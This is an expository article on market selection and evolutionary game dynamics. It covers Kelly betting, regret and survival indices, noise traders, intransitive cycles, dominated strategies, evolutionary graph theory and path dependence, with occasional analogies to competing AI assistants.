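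### Betting one's beliefs

An agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible should choose stakes that maximise the expected logarithm of stake ÷ price. This logarithm is ln(stake) − ln(price), and the agent takes the price as given, so the best stakes equal the agent's own probabilities at every price. This is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Easley and colleagues describe it as betting one's beliefs.

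The rule is more cautious than one that maximises expected wealth. When the price of the event is 0.65 and A believes its chance is 0.6, A expects each unit staked against the event to return 0.4/0.35, or about 1.14. Staking everything against the event would therefore maximise A's expected wealth for the round. But A would have a 60% chance of going bankrupt each round, and about one chance in 10,000 of lasting ten rounds. Easley and colleagues note that any agent that repeatedly stakes nothing on a possible outcome vanishes.

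A bettor that knows the true chances can follow the Kelly rule without knowing anything about its rivals. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (Zhitlukhin, 2019) proves a similar result for assets whose payoffs vary continuously. If all investors put the same fraction of their wealth into the market, an investor can construct a strategy that keeps a positive share of wealth whatever the others do. All strategies with this property become alike in the long run.

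### Regret and survival

Real agents seldom know the true chances, and they change their bets as they learn. Relative entropy is then replaced by regret, the amount by which an agent's total log growth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose the event occurs in 126 of 200 rounds, so the best fixed strategy would have staked 63% on it. A, staking 60%, has a regret of 0.38 nats, and B, staking 70%, has a regret of 2.24 nats. A's wealth has grown by a factor of about 6.5 relative to B's, and the logarithm of that factor is exactly the difference between their regrets, about 1.87 nats.

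This works for any two agents after any number of rounds, however they choose their bets, because both fall short of the same benchmark:

ln(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + ln(initial ratio).

The regret theorem of Easley and colleagues follows from this identity. An agent vanishes if its regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that grows without limit. It survives, in their strict sense, if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

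Computer scientists usually use a much weaker standard. They call a learner *no-regret* if its average regret per round tends to zero, and an agent can meet that standard and still be ruined. Suppose a learner starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. If the true chance is 0.6, the squared error of its estimate after t rounds is about 0.24/t. The relative entropy of a small error is about the squared error divided by 2 × 0.24, which is 1/(2t) here. Over T rounds, the total loss is roughly half the logarithm of T, which grows without limit even though the average loss per round tends to zero.

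In a million rounds, that is between 6 and 7 nats, or less than 0.00001 nats per round, but it reduces the learner's wealth several hundred-fold relative to that of a rival who knew the chance from the start. The rival has some regret too, because the best strategy in hindsight is fitted to the actual results. With two possible outcomes, the rival's regret averages only about half a nat and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The multiplier on ln T also matters, because the wealth of an agent whose regret grows like 2 ln T shrinks towards zero relative to that of an agent whose regret grows like ln T.

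A Bayesian learner with a short list of hypotheses does better if the truth is on the list. If it divides its money equally among ten funds, each of which always bets on one hypothesis, the fund with the true hypothesis grows as fast as a rival who knows the truth. The learner's wealth relative to that rival's therefore never falls below a tenth of its starting level, so its regret never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The wealth of any competitor whose regret keeps growing eventually becomes negligible compared with the learner's.

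Easley and colleagues simulated two such learners, one with three hypotheses and the other with four. Each set included the true hypothesis. Neither learner drives the other out, but the one with three hypotheses gains an early lead and keeps it. Nearly all of each learner's money ends up in its true fund, which started with a third of the first learner's wealth and a quarter of the second's. If the two learners start with equal wealth, their shares should settle at about 57% and 43%.

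### Small errors that ruin a Bayesian

If the truth is missing from a Bayesian learner's list of hypotheses, the learner converges to the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy and then loses a fixed amount every round. Its share of the wealth tends to zero in competition with any no-regret learner. In another simulation by Easley and colleagues, the true chance was 0.7 and a Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its opponent used a standard trial-and-error algorithm to choose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The Bayesian settled quickly on 0.8 and held at least half the wealth about half of the time during the first 10,000 rounds. In the second half of a million-round run, its opponent held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

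How long a flawed agent lasts depends on the size of its error. A bettor that always estimates a 0.6 chance as 0.61 loses about 0.0002 nats per round to a rival that knows the true chance. Its wealth relative to that rival halves in about 3,300 rounds, which is about nine years of daily bets or 275 years of monthly ones. Halving the error roughly quadruples that time. Against the learner that started with no idea of the chance, this bettor would typically stay ahead for about 20,000 rounds.

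Faulty updating can be as harmful as a faulty list. Easley and colleagues analyse a learner that has the truth on its list but sometimes gives new evidence slightly too much weight and its existing beliefs too little, and sometimes does the reverse. The errors are equally likely in both directions and average zero, yet the learner never settles on the truth. If each error is 10%, one error in each direction multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. After 1,000 rounds, the earliest evidence typically keeps less than 1% of its weight. The learner therefore keeps reacting to recent chance events, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

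Even a perfect Bayesian does badly if the world changes. Suppose it considers only the chances 0.6 and 0.4, and the truth is 0.6 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to 0.4. By then the learner has so much evidence for 0.6 that it needs about 1,000 more rounds to favour 0.4. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount, 1/t² in round t, to the weight of every hypothesis. In this example the learner would then recover in about 170 rounds. With this addition, regret stays bounded when nothing changes and grows only logarithmically when there are a few shifts.

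They also propose that a Bayesian run a no-regret algorithm in the background and switch to it permanently if its results fall too far behind. The permitted shortfall grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so bad luck alone seldom triggers the switch. The Bayesian's expected regret stays bounded if the truth is on its list, and its average regret per round still tends to zero if it isn't.

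All of this assumes that gains compound. Easley and colleagues point out that where payoffs simply add up, as in many models of auctions and online retail, a slow learner may keep earning a profit every round. It faces ruin only if its past results limit how much it can stake later.

### Saving can outweigh accuracy

So far every agent has kept all its wealth in the market. Suppose instead that A keeps 96% of its wealth each round and spends the rest, while B keeps 99%. The wealth ratio now also changes by a factor of 0.96/0.99 each round. Blume and Easley's *survival index* combines the two effects:

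survival index = ln(fraction kept) − relative entropy.

| | Fraction kept | ln(fraction kept) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| B | 99% | −0.0101 | 0.0226 | −0.0326 |

B's log wealth grows about 0.0082 nats per round faster than A's despite B's worse forecast, so the ratio of B's wealth to A's doubles about every 85 rounds. The price of the event converges to 0.7, which is wrong even though an accurate bettor took part. A would win only if it kept more than about 96.8% of its wealth each round.

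Any regular cost proportional to wealth has the same effect. An agent that spends 3% of its wealth per round on computing to improve its forecasts must lower its relative entropy by just over 0.03 nats to break even. That is more than B could gain by correcting its forecast completely.

When agents are equally accurate, the one that saves the most comes to dominate. The economist Robert Becker proved a well-known version of this in 1980, for an economy without uncertainty in which households cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others own none but still earn wages to live on.

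### When traders choose how much to save

A fixed saving rate suits a program that follows a set rule, but economists usually assume that traders decide how much to save. They describe a trader's patience by its *discount factor*, the weight it gives to consumption in the next period relative to the present one. A trader with logarithmic utility saves exactly this fraction of its wealth, so the survival index above applies directly.

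In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved that, in one class of economies with complete markets, if all traders have the same discount factor and some have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs become correct survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every efficient allocation of resources. In complete markets with bounded total resources, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

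In the proof, each trader shifts consumption between dates and circumstances until the value of a little more consumption, multiplied by the trader's discounted probability of those circumstances, is proportional to its price. Dividing this condition for trader A by the same condition for trader B again cancels the price. Suppose that, as events unfold, B's discounted probability of what has happened becomes negligible compared with A's. The value of extra consumption to B must then grow without limit relative to its value to A. Because A cannot consume more than the economy's bounded total, the value of extra consumption to A always stays above some positive minimum. Its value to B must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption falls towards zero. Risk aversion affects how quickly this happens.

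Attitudes to risk do matter, however, if saving rates are fixed. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) describes work from 1992 in which Blume and Easley compared traders who all save at the same rate. Traders who bet in proportion to accurate beliefs win. A trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk makes different bets, and can lose to one whose mistaken beliefs happen to bring its bets closer to the Kelly rule. For agents with fixed saving rates, one should therefore measure the stakes they choose, because accurate stated probabilities are not enough.

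A trader must have the highest survival index to survive, but when several traders share it, having it is not always enough. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that two tied traders can keep exchanging the lead. If the true chance of an event is 60%, a bettor who puts it at 70% is almost exactly tied with one who puts it at 49.4%. In an exact tie, each would repeatedly hold nearly all the wealth, and the price would keep swinging between their two forecasts.

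With four or more possible outcomes, a tied trader can vanish if its beliefs lie in the middle of the others', in a precise geometric sense. Whichever outcomes occur more often than expected, some rival has bet more heavily on them than the middle trader has. With two or three outcomes, the accumulated luck keeps returning to near zero, which lets the middle trader recover for a while, but with four or more it eventually moves away from zero for good. Even the trader with the most accurate beliefs can vanish this way, if its rivals make up for their errors by being more patient.

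### Risk aversion matters again in a growing economy

The bounded total is essential to these results. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied an economy whose resources grow and found that survival also depends on risk aversion. Economists measure this with a coefficient that equals 1 for a trader with logarithmic preferences and is higher for a trader who dislikes risk more. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey derives a similar condition, which is equivalent to adding one term to the index:

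survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy − risk aversion × growth rate.

Yan's own index has the opposite sign, so the trader with the lowest value survives.

Suppose A and B are equally patient and total resources grow by 2% per round. If A's coefficient is 3 and B's is 1, A loses about 0.040 nats per round to B through the new term. This outweighs the 0.0226 nats that A gains from its better forecast, and B takes over. In a shrinking economy the new term would favour A.

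A trader with a high coefficient also values extra consumption less once it is rich. If it expects to be richer later, it prefers to consume more now, so it invests less. Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation holds in an economy with no uncertainty, so the effect comes from preferences about when to consume and does not depend on risk.

Yan also found that traders with incorrect beliefs cannot survive in the limit if everyone has the same preferences. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2012) extended the model to traders who learn from a public signal. A trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise can outlast one who greatly overrates it. Predicting which agent will last therefore requires knowing how much weight each gives to information, as well as which one uses more of it.

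### Disagreements that nobody can bet on

An accurate trader takes money from an inaccurate one by betting against it. In an incomplete market, such a bet may not exist. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example in which two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other always expects the asset to triple their money. With the preferences in the example, the optimist saves more because it expects a higher return. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to about 2.5% in nine periods. In a more elaborate version, adding an asset that lets the traders bet on the return makes the optimist's share fall toward zero instead.

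The optimist's error helped because it led to more saving. Other errors have no effect because no available bet depends on them. If traders can bet only on whether it will rain, a trader can be badly wrong about how often dry days are windy without losing anything. Coury and Sciubba prove that, in incomplete markets, many different beliefs can support exactly the same trades, so a trader's survival doesn't show that its beliefs are correct. They also construct economies in which a trader survives and influences prices despite being less patient and less accurate than its rival.

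This limits what accuracy alone can predict. Before applying the relative-entropy law to people, or to language models that trade, one would have to check that the market contains bets on the questions they disagree about.

### High average returns and noise traders

*Noise traders* buy and sell on irrelevant information. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that such traders could, as a group, come to dominate a market. In their model, noise traders underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher average returns. Most of them do badly, but a few do so well that the group's share of wealth rises.

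Blume and Easley reject this argument for any market with a finite number of traders. In their model, each trader bets repeatedly on its own coin, and a correct bet pays double the stake. Suppose every coin lands heads 60% of the time. Accurate traders stake 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails, while noise traders stake 90% and 10%.

| | Average return per round | Average log growth per round |
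|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | 4% | +0.020 nats |
| Noise trader | 16% | −0.291 nats |

A typical noise trader loses about a quarter of its wealth per round, although the average return is 16%. After 100 rounds, that average comes mainly from traders whose coins landed heads about 93 times, and fewer than one in a trillion traders are that lucky. A population of realistic size would almost certainly contain no such trader, so the noise traders' share of wealth would shrink towards zero. De Long and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they averaged over infinitely many traders before letting time run.

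Their model also treated prices as given, so noise traders could grow rich without their trades affecting prices. Blume and Easley argue that if noise traders' beliefs did move prices, accurate traders might be able to profit from the errors. The coin example shows that an agent with a high average return can still face near-certain ruin, so a forecaster should use the average logarithm of the agent's returns instead.

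### Copying the leader

The relative-entropy law compares agents two at a time, but a trader in a market competes with everyone at once. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, shows that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify a trader who is heading for ruin. His example is a trader who always copies the rival who has done best so far, a strategy that some online brokers offer their customers.

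Suppose a coin is fair and two rivals start with equal wealth. One always stakes 60% of its wealth on heads and 40% on tails, and the other does the reverse. They are equally wrong, so the lead keeps changing, and the rival ahead is the one whose favoured side has come up more often. On the toss that puts a new leader in front, the copier is still using the old leader's bet. It has 40% on the winning side while the new leader has 60%, so it loses a third of its wealth relative to the new leader. After ten changes it has lost about 98% of its wealth relative to the leader. The lead changes about 40 times on average in 10,000 tosses, and in the long run the copier's share of wealth falls towards zero.

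Neither rival pulls ahead of the copier permanently. Whenever one rival falls far behind, the copier is imitating the other and may overtake the trailing rival. Comparing the copier with each rival separately therefore doesn't show that the copier will vanish, and Massari notes that one earlier criterion wrongly implied that it would dominate.

Massari's condition instead compares a trader with the whole market. A trader's score is the probability that its beliefs gave to everything that has happened so far, discounted according to its patience. In complete markets with bounded resources, a trader vanishes if and only if its score becomes negligible compared with the highest score in the market at each moment. Different traders may have the highest score at different times.

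Copying the market price works better than copying the leader. In the simple market described above, an agent that stakes exactly the current price on each outcome multiplies its share by price ÷ price, which is 1, so its share never changes. It therefore survives alongside the most accurate trader without any forecasting ability of its own. When traders choose how much to save, this result requires them to have logarithmic preferences. Massari shows that if two or more leaders alternate forever, a trader who adopts the market's beliefs dominates when everyone is more risk-averse than logarithmic preferences imply, and vanishes when everyone is less so.

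He also proves that adding a third trader can reverse which of two losing traders does better. The ratio of the two losers' consumption is independent of prices only if they have the same risk aversion. Otherwise they respond differently to the prices the winner sets, so a new winner can change their order. Testing two agents in isolation can therefore give a ranking that is wrong once a stronger competitor joins.

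### Luck among very many traders

If enough traders hold different beliefs, one of them will be right by chance. For example, if a coin is tossed ten times and each of 1,024 people is certain of a different sequence, one of them will have predicted every toss. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, shows that traders who are lucky in this way can beat skilled traders when there is a continuous range of beliefs.

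In his main example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball. Each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw, so they always know the correct chance of red. Each unskilled trader always believes in one fixed chance of red, and the group's beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. Although all the unskilled traders are wrong, their group takes over if everyone's risk aversion is below 1.

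As a group, the unskilled traders give every sequence of draws the same probability as the skilled traders do, because the urn behaves exactly as if its draws were independent, with a fixed chance picked at random beforehand. The group therefore loses nothing through inaccuracy. But each member expects unusually high returns if its own favourite chance is right, and so saves more when its risk aversion is below 1. When risk aversion is one half, the skilled group's wealth relative to the unskilled group's shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of time.

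Within the winning group, the traders whose fixed belief happens to match the proportion at which the urn settles end up with the money. Nobody could have identified them at the start, since every belief was equally likely to match. Prices still become accurate, even though the accurate traders who could have set them have lost their wealth.

A real market has a limited number of types, so the closest fixed belief will usually be slightly wrong and eventually lose to a skilled agent. But this can take a very long time. With 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs, the nearest is never off by more than 0.0005. If the urn settles near one half, an error that small reduces log wealth by less than one nat over a million rounds.

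## Theory: proofs that local facts can fail to settle the outcome

A third trader could reverse the order of two losing traders in the betting markets of the previous section. When agents interact directly, a third type can prevent any type from winning. This is one of five known ways in which correct local measurements fail to determine the outcome. The others come from the rule agents follow when they switch, the network that links them, the amount of computation needed, and chance events early on.

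### Types that beat each other in a circle

Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. Such contests are called intransitive. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* mentions the mating strategies of male lizards and economists' models of price dispersion as other examples.

Suppose a population is 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Rock then averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, Paper 0.3 and Scissors −0.2. Paper grows, which later helps Scissors, whose growth then helps Rock, and so on.

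To see where this leads under replicator dynamics, multiply the three shares together. The product is largest when the shares are equal and approaches zero when any type nears extinction. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff, which works out as

(win − loss) × (1 − 3Q),

where Q is Rock × Paper + Paper × Scissors + Scissors × Rock, using the types' shares. The second bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so the direction depends only on whether a win earns more than a loss costs. At the starting shares above, the bracket is 0.07.

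| A win earns | A loss costs | Product of shares at the start | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | rises at 7% per unit of time | spirals inward to one third each |
| 1 | 1 | stays constant | circles for ever, each share moving between about 18% and 52% |
| 1 | 2 | falls at 7% per unit of time | spirals outward, with each type repeatedly coming closer to extinction |

Each pairing has the same winner in all three rows, so a forecaster who knew only those winners could not tell whether the types would coexist in fixed proportions or take turns making up nearly the whole population.

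Even exact payoffs may not be enough to predict the outcome if one doesn't know how often agents revise their choices. Suppose shares change in discrete steps and each type's multiplier is 1 plus its payoff. In the balanced game of the middle row, the multipliers start at 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8. They average 1, but their product is 0.936, so the shares now spiral outward.

Long-run average shares are easier to predict. In the balanced game in continuous time, each type's share returns to its starting value after every full cycle, so its average payoff over the cycle must equal the population's, which is zero. Rock's payoff is the share of Scissors minus the share of Paper, so those two shares have the same average, and the same holds for the other pairs. Each type therefore averages one third, although which type leads at a given time depends on the starting shares and the time elapsed.

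### Chaos between two learners

When shares cycle regularly, someone who measured them precisely could still predict who will lead next month. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that even this prediction can fail. They studied two players of rock-paper-scissors who each adjust how often they use each move according to how well it has been doing. This learning follows a pair of linked replicator equations, which can also describe two populations whose members interact with each other, such as buyers' agents and sellers' agents.

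If ties are worth nothing, learning follows regular, repeating patterns. Sato and colleagues then let one player gain 0.25 from each tie and the other lose 0.25. The second player always started with 50% Rock and 25% each of the other moves. When the first player started with 50% Rock, 3% Paper and 47% Scissors, the path was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Moving one percentage point from Scissors to Paper made the path regular. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that, according to Sato and colleagues, no one can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

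In the most chaotic of these cases, which started with 1% Paper, small errors grew at an average rate of about 0.049 per unit of time. An error therefore doubles about every 14 units and becomes a million times larger in about 280. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 47 units.

The average payoff is predictable here too. Over time, each player earns on average what it would if both chose each move with probability one third. The result also depends on the learners' memory. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, learners whose memories fade can settle into repeating cycles but can also behave chaotically.

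### Inferior strategies that survive

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy earns more in every possible mix of the population. Under replicator dynamics, it is safe to predict that such a strategy will vanish, even if the population cycles. If one strategy always earns 0.1 less than another, its share relative to the other's shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in 100 units of time, whatever the remaining types do.

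Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that this prediction fails for a large class of other rules. For every rule in the class, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps a positive share from most starting points. The rule has to meet four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares never cause a jump in behaviour.
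- While the population is changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population comes to rest only when no agent could gain by switching.
- If the best strategy has no users, some agents discover it.

Replicator dynamics fails the last two conditions, because nobody can copy a strategy that has no users.

The simplest examples start from a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers an agent's payoff more than a win raises it, so the population keeps cycling. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of Scissors that wins and loses against the same strategies but always gets a slightly lower payoff. Suppose each agent compares its own payoff with that of every other strategy, however few agents use it, and switches with a probability proportional to the gain.

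Take a population with 10% Rock, 60% Paper and 30% Scissors or Twin, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −2, and Twin's handicap is 0.1. Paper scores −0.5 on average, Scissors 0.4 and Twin 0.3. A Paper user would gain 0.9 by switching to Scissors and 0.8 by switching to Twin, so about 47% of those who leave Paper choose Twin. Twin users would gain only 0.1 by switching to Scissors, so they switch slowly. Before most of them have left, the cycle repeats and more users switch to Twin.

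Under copying, by contrast, few people choose Twin once it is rare, because few people meet anyone who uses it. Its disadvantage then builds up from one cycle to the next.

Twin can survive with a large handicap. With these payoffs and this switching rule, Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated that Twin keeps returning to at least 10% of the population for handicaps of up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for handicaps of up to 0.66. If agents compare each strategy's payoff with the population's average instead of with their own payoff, the limit for 10% falls to 0.14. Twin, though dominated, also survived in another example where agents mostly copied, with nine tenths of the switching following the replicator rule and one tenth following direct comparison. For AI assistants, the equivalent would be a market where most people copy a colleague but a few read the test results themselves.

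*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that even under pure copying, dominated strategies can survive if the copying rule favours either rare or common strategies. A rule can favour rare strategies by accident. For example, a user might ask ten people which assistant they have and then choose from the list of names, ignoring how often each name came up. An assistant with one user among the ten then gets the same consideration as one with nine.

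The outcome also depends on how growth responds to payoff. Suppose one type earns 4 and 0 in alternate periods, a second earns 0 and 4, and a third always earns 1.9. An even mix of the first two always earns 2, so it dominates the third. If log growth is proportional to payoff, the third type loses. But if log growth is proportional to the square root of payoff, the first two types average 1 while the third averages about 1.38, so the third takes over. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) identified a condition that rules out such cases, called convex monotonicity. Under any growth rule that meets this condition, all strictly dominated strategies vanish if every strategy starts with some users. If a rule bases growth on current payoffs but violates the condition, a dominated strategy can survive in some game.

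All the examples with a twin depend on the population never settling down. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that if it settles, payoffs do too, and even simple switching rules then lead agents to the best available strategy.

### The same advantage on different networks

In a mixed population of 512 agents, a single newcomer with a constant 2% advantage takes over with a probability of about 2%. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) showed how much this probability can change when successful agents can replace only their neighbours (birth–death updating).

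Some networks don't change the fixation probability. An agent's position is *hot* if copies from its neighbours often replace the agent there, and *cold* if they seldom do. Lieberman and colleagues proved that if all positions are equally hot, the fixation probability is the same as in a mixed population. This result covers rings, regular grids and many less regular networks.

The other extreme is a chain in which each agent can replace only the next one. No agent can replace the first, so a newcomer takes over only if it happens to start there. With 512 agents, the probability is 1/512, or about 0.2%, however large the newcomer's advantage. An organisation in which instructions pass only downwards has the same structure.

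A star, with one central agent linked to all the others, has the opposite effect. The centre is very hot because every outer agent's copies land there, while each outer position is cold. To spread from one outer position to another, a newcomer's type must get a copy into the centre, then reproduce from there before another outer agent's copy replaces it. Fitness helps at both steps, so a relative fitness of r on a large star has the same effect as r² in a mixed population. A 2% advantage acts like an advantage of about 4%, which nearly doubles the probability of taking over, to almost 4%.

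Lieberman and colleagues also described more elaborate "super-stars" that would bring the fixation probability close to 1 for any advantage. *On the fixation probability of superstars* later proved their formula wrong as stated, though its writers still believed that the probability approaches 1. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, list several other networks on which the probability comes arbitrarily close to 1. But the average time to fixation grows without limit as the amplification increases, according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*.

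These effects depend on the updating rule. Under death–birth updating, neighbours compete for a dead agent's place. An outer agent of a star has only one neighbour, the centre, which takes the place without competition. Fitness matters only when the centre dies, which happens in one update out of N, so the star now reduces the newcomer's chances. Svoboda and colleagues found that networks known to amplify selection under one rule suppressed it under the other, but they also constructed large networks that amplify it under both, for fitness advantages of up to 20%.

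Small departures from birth–death updating can reverse the star's effect. In *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Dew and Overton (2025) added a natural death rate, at which agents disappear for reasons unrelated to competition. When residents reproduce at rate 1, a star of N agents suppresses advantageous newcomers once the death rate exceeds 1/√N, which is about 0.044 for 512 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. If agents disappear when subscriptions lapse, even a low lapse rate could therefore make a large star suppress advantageous newcomers instead of amplifying them.

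When payoffs come from a game, the outcome also depends on who plays whom. Suppose agents sit in a ring and each can replace only the agent on its right. A block of cooperators among defectors then grows when its rightmost cooperator replaces a defector, and shrinks when the defector just to its left replaces a cooperator. If everyone plays with the agent on their left, that cooperator plays with another cooperator and that defector plays with another defector. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 1, so the block tends to grow. If everyone plays with the agent on their right instead, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 3, and the block shrinks.

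### What one can calculate for any network

The rule described earlier uses a single number σ to capture the effect of the network on any two-type game, but it does not include a way to find σ for an irregular network. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a general, exact method for weak selection, developed first for death–birth updating.

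The method takes two agents and traces each one's line of descent back from neighbour to neighbour until the two lines meet. The average time this takes is the pair's *coalescence time*, and a short time means that the two are likely to be of the same type. The coalescence times satisfy a set of linear equations, one for each pair. For 512 agents that is about 131,000 equations, which a computer can solve.

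Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times of agents at the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps. If t₃ is greater than t₁, cooperation does better than defection when

benefit ÷ cost > t₂ ÷ (t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator competes for empty places with agents two steps away. It receives benefits from its neighbours, who are one step away, while its competitors receive benefits from their own neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator. Cooperation therefore has an advantage if the cooperator's neighbours are sufficiently more likely to be cooperators than its competitors' neighbours are. On a star, any walk with an odd number of steps leads from the centre to an outer agent or from an outer agent to the centre, so t₁ equals t₃ and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

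Linking the centres of two large stars lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2, while linking two of their outer agents instead lowers it to 3. One link among hundreds can therefore decide whether cooperation has any chance, even though it barely changes the number of neighbours each agent has. Allen and colleagues also found networks of six agents that have the same neighbour counts but different thresholds.

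They also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, cooperation could succeed if its benefit was large enough. The formula is exact only for weak selection, but in simulations it was still highly accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by up to 2.5%.

### Questions that no fast method can answer in general

Outside weak selection, a forecaster may know every payoff and every link and still be unable to work out the result. In a well-mixed population of 512 agents, the forecaster only needs to track how many agents are of the new type, which gives 513 possible states. On a network, the positions of those agents also matter, so there are 2⁵¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

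A problem with many states may still have a shortcut that makes it easy. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, proved that for some games a general shortcut is very unlikely to exist. They asked whether a single newcomer in a random position has any chance of taking over, and what that chance is to within a small error.

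In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the population size. "Linear" fitness is the sum of an agent's payoffs from all its neighbours, or zero if that sum is negative.

| Setting | Any chance at all? | How large a chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed population, any two-type game | easy | easy |
| Network, constant fitness | easy | no proof that it is hard |
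| Network, two-type game, linear fitness | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Separate networks for playing and replacing, linear fitness | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fitness rises exponentially with payoff | easy | PSPACE-complete |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the choices that make the formula true, and PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be even harder. A fast method for solving any of these problems would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

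In one game used in the proofs, newcomers earn 1 from each resident neighbour and lose 1 for each neighbour of their own type, while residents earn nothing and never reproduce. A newcomer can therefore spread only while fewer than half of its neighbours are newcomers. The difficulty comes from the order in which newcomers fill positions, because in the wrong order they crowd each other and get stuck. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues show how to turn any logical formula of a standard form into a network that these newcomers can fill only if the formula has a solution. With exponential fitness nobody gets permanently stuck, so a newcomer has some chance of filling any connected network, but calculating that chance remains hard.

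These theorems concern the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that works for every network and every payoff table. But the networks in the proofs are artificial, and the networks that link real agents may be much easier. It is also still possible to simulate a particular population many times, but that means following the whole population to the end, which predicting from local facts was supposed to avoid.

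### Early accidents

Where there is a tipping point, which type wins depends on the starting shares. If those shares are close to the tipping point, or no type has any users yet, the winner depends on chance. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) analysed this for technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them.

Suppose two new assistants, A and B, have no users. People arrive one at a time and permanently choose one. Half prefer A by 9.5 points, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each user an assistant already has adds one point to its value. At first, everyone chooses the assistant they prefer. But once one assistant leads by ten users, its lead outweighs any preference, and everyone who arrives later chooses it.

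Two runs with the same assistants, preferences and payoffs can end with different assistants dominating. The digits of π after the decimal point can serve as a random list of arrivals, with odd digits for people who prefer A and even digits for those who prefer B. Starting from the first digit, A leads by seven after 15 arrivals, is level with B after 36, and leads by ten after 48. By the 1,000th arrival, A has 981 users and B has 19. Starting from the 51st digit, B leads by ten after 28 arrivals and has 991 users by the 1,000th.

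*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that this is the gambler's ruin problem, so the odds can be calculated. With equal preferences, each assistant wins half the time, after 100 arrivals on average. If 55% of people prefer A, A wins about 88% of the time, so the less popular assistant still wins in about one case in eight. With equal preferences, an early lead of three users raises the leader's chance of winning to 65%.

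Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people use them. Early luck then averages out, and with equal preferences the market splits evenly. Under increasing returns, small incentives can no longer change the outcome once one side has won, because the leader's advantage keeps growing.

Success can reinforce itself without one competitor taking over. In Massari's urn of red and white balls, drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, yet the final share of red can be anything between 0 and 1. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general version, in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its share. If the more common colour's chance is always greater than its share, one colour ends up with nearly all the balls, but we can't tell in advance which one.

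The early record of such a process helps to predict its future. If 70 of the first 100 draws from the simple urn are red, the final share of red will very probably lie between 61% and 78%. But we can't tell from the record why red is ahead. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, show that the urn produces exactly the same statistics as a model without reinforcement, in which each individual has a fixed talent drawn at random. No statistical test can distinguish the two, even with many individuals' complete records. They also prove that every model of fixed talent has an equivalent in which only past success matters.

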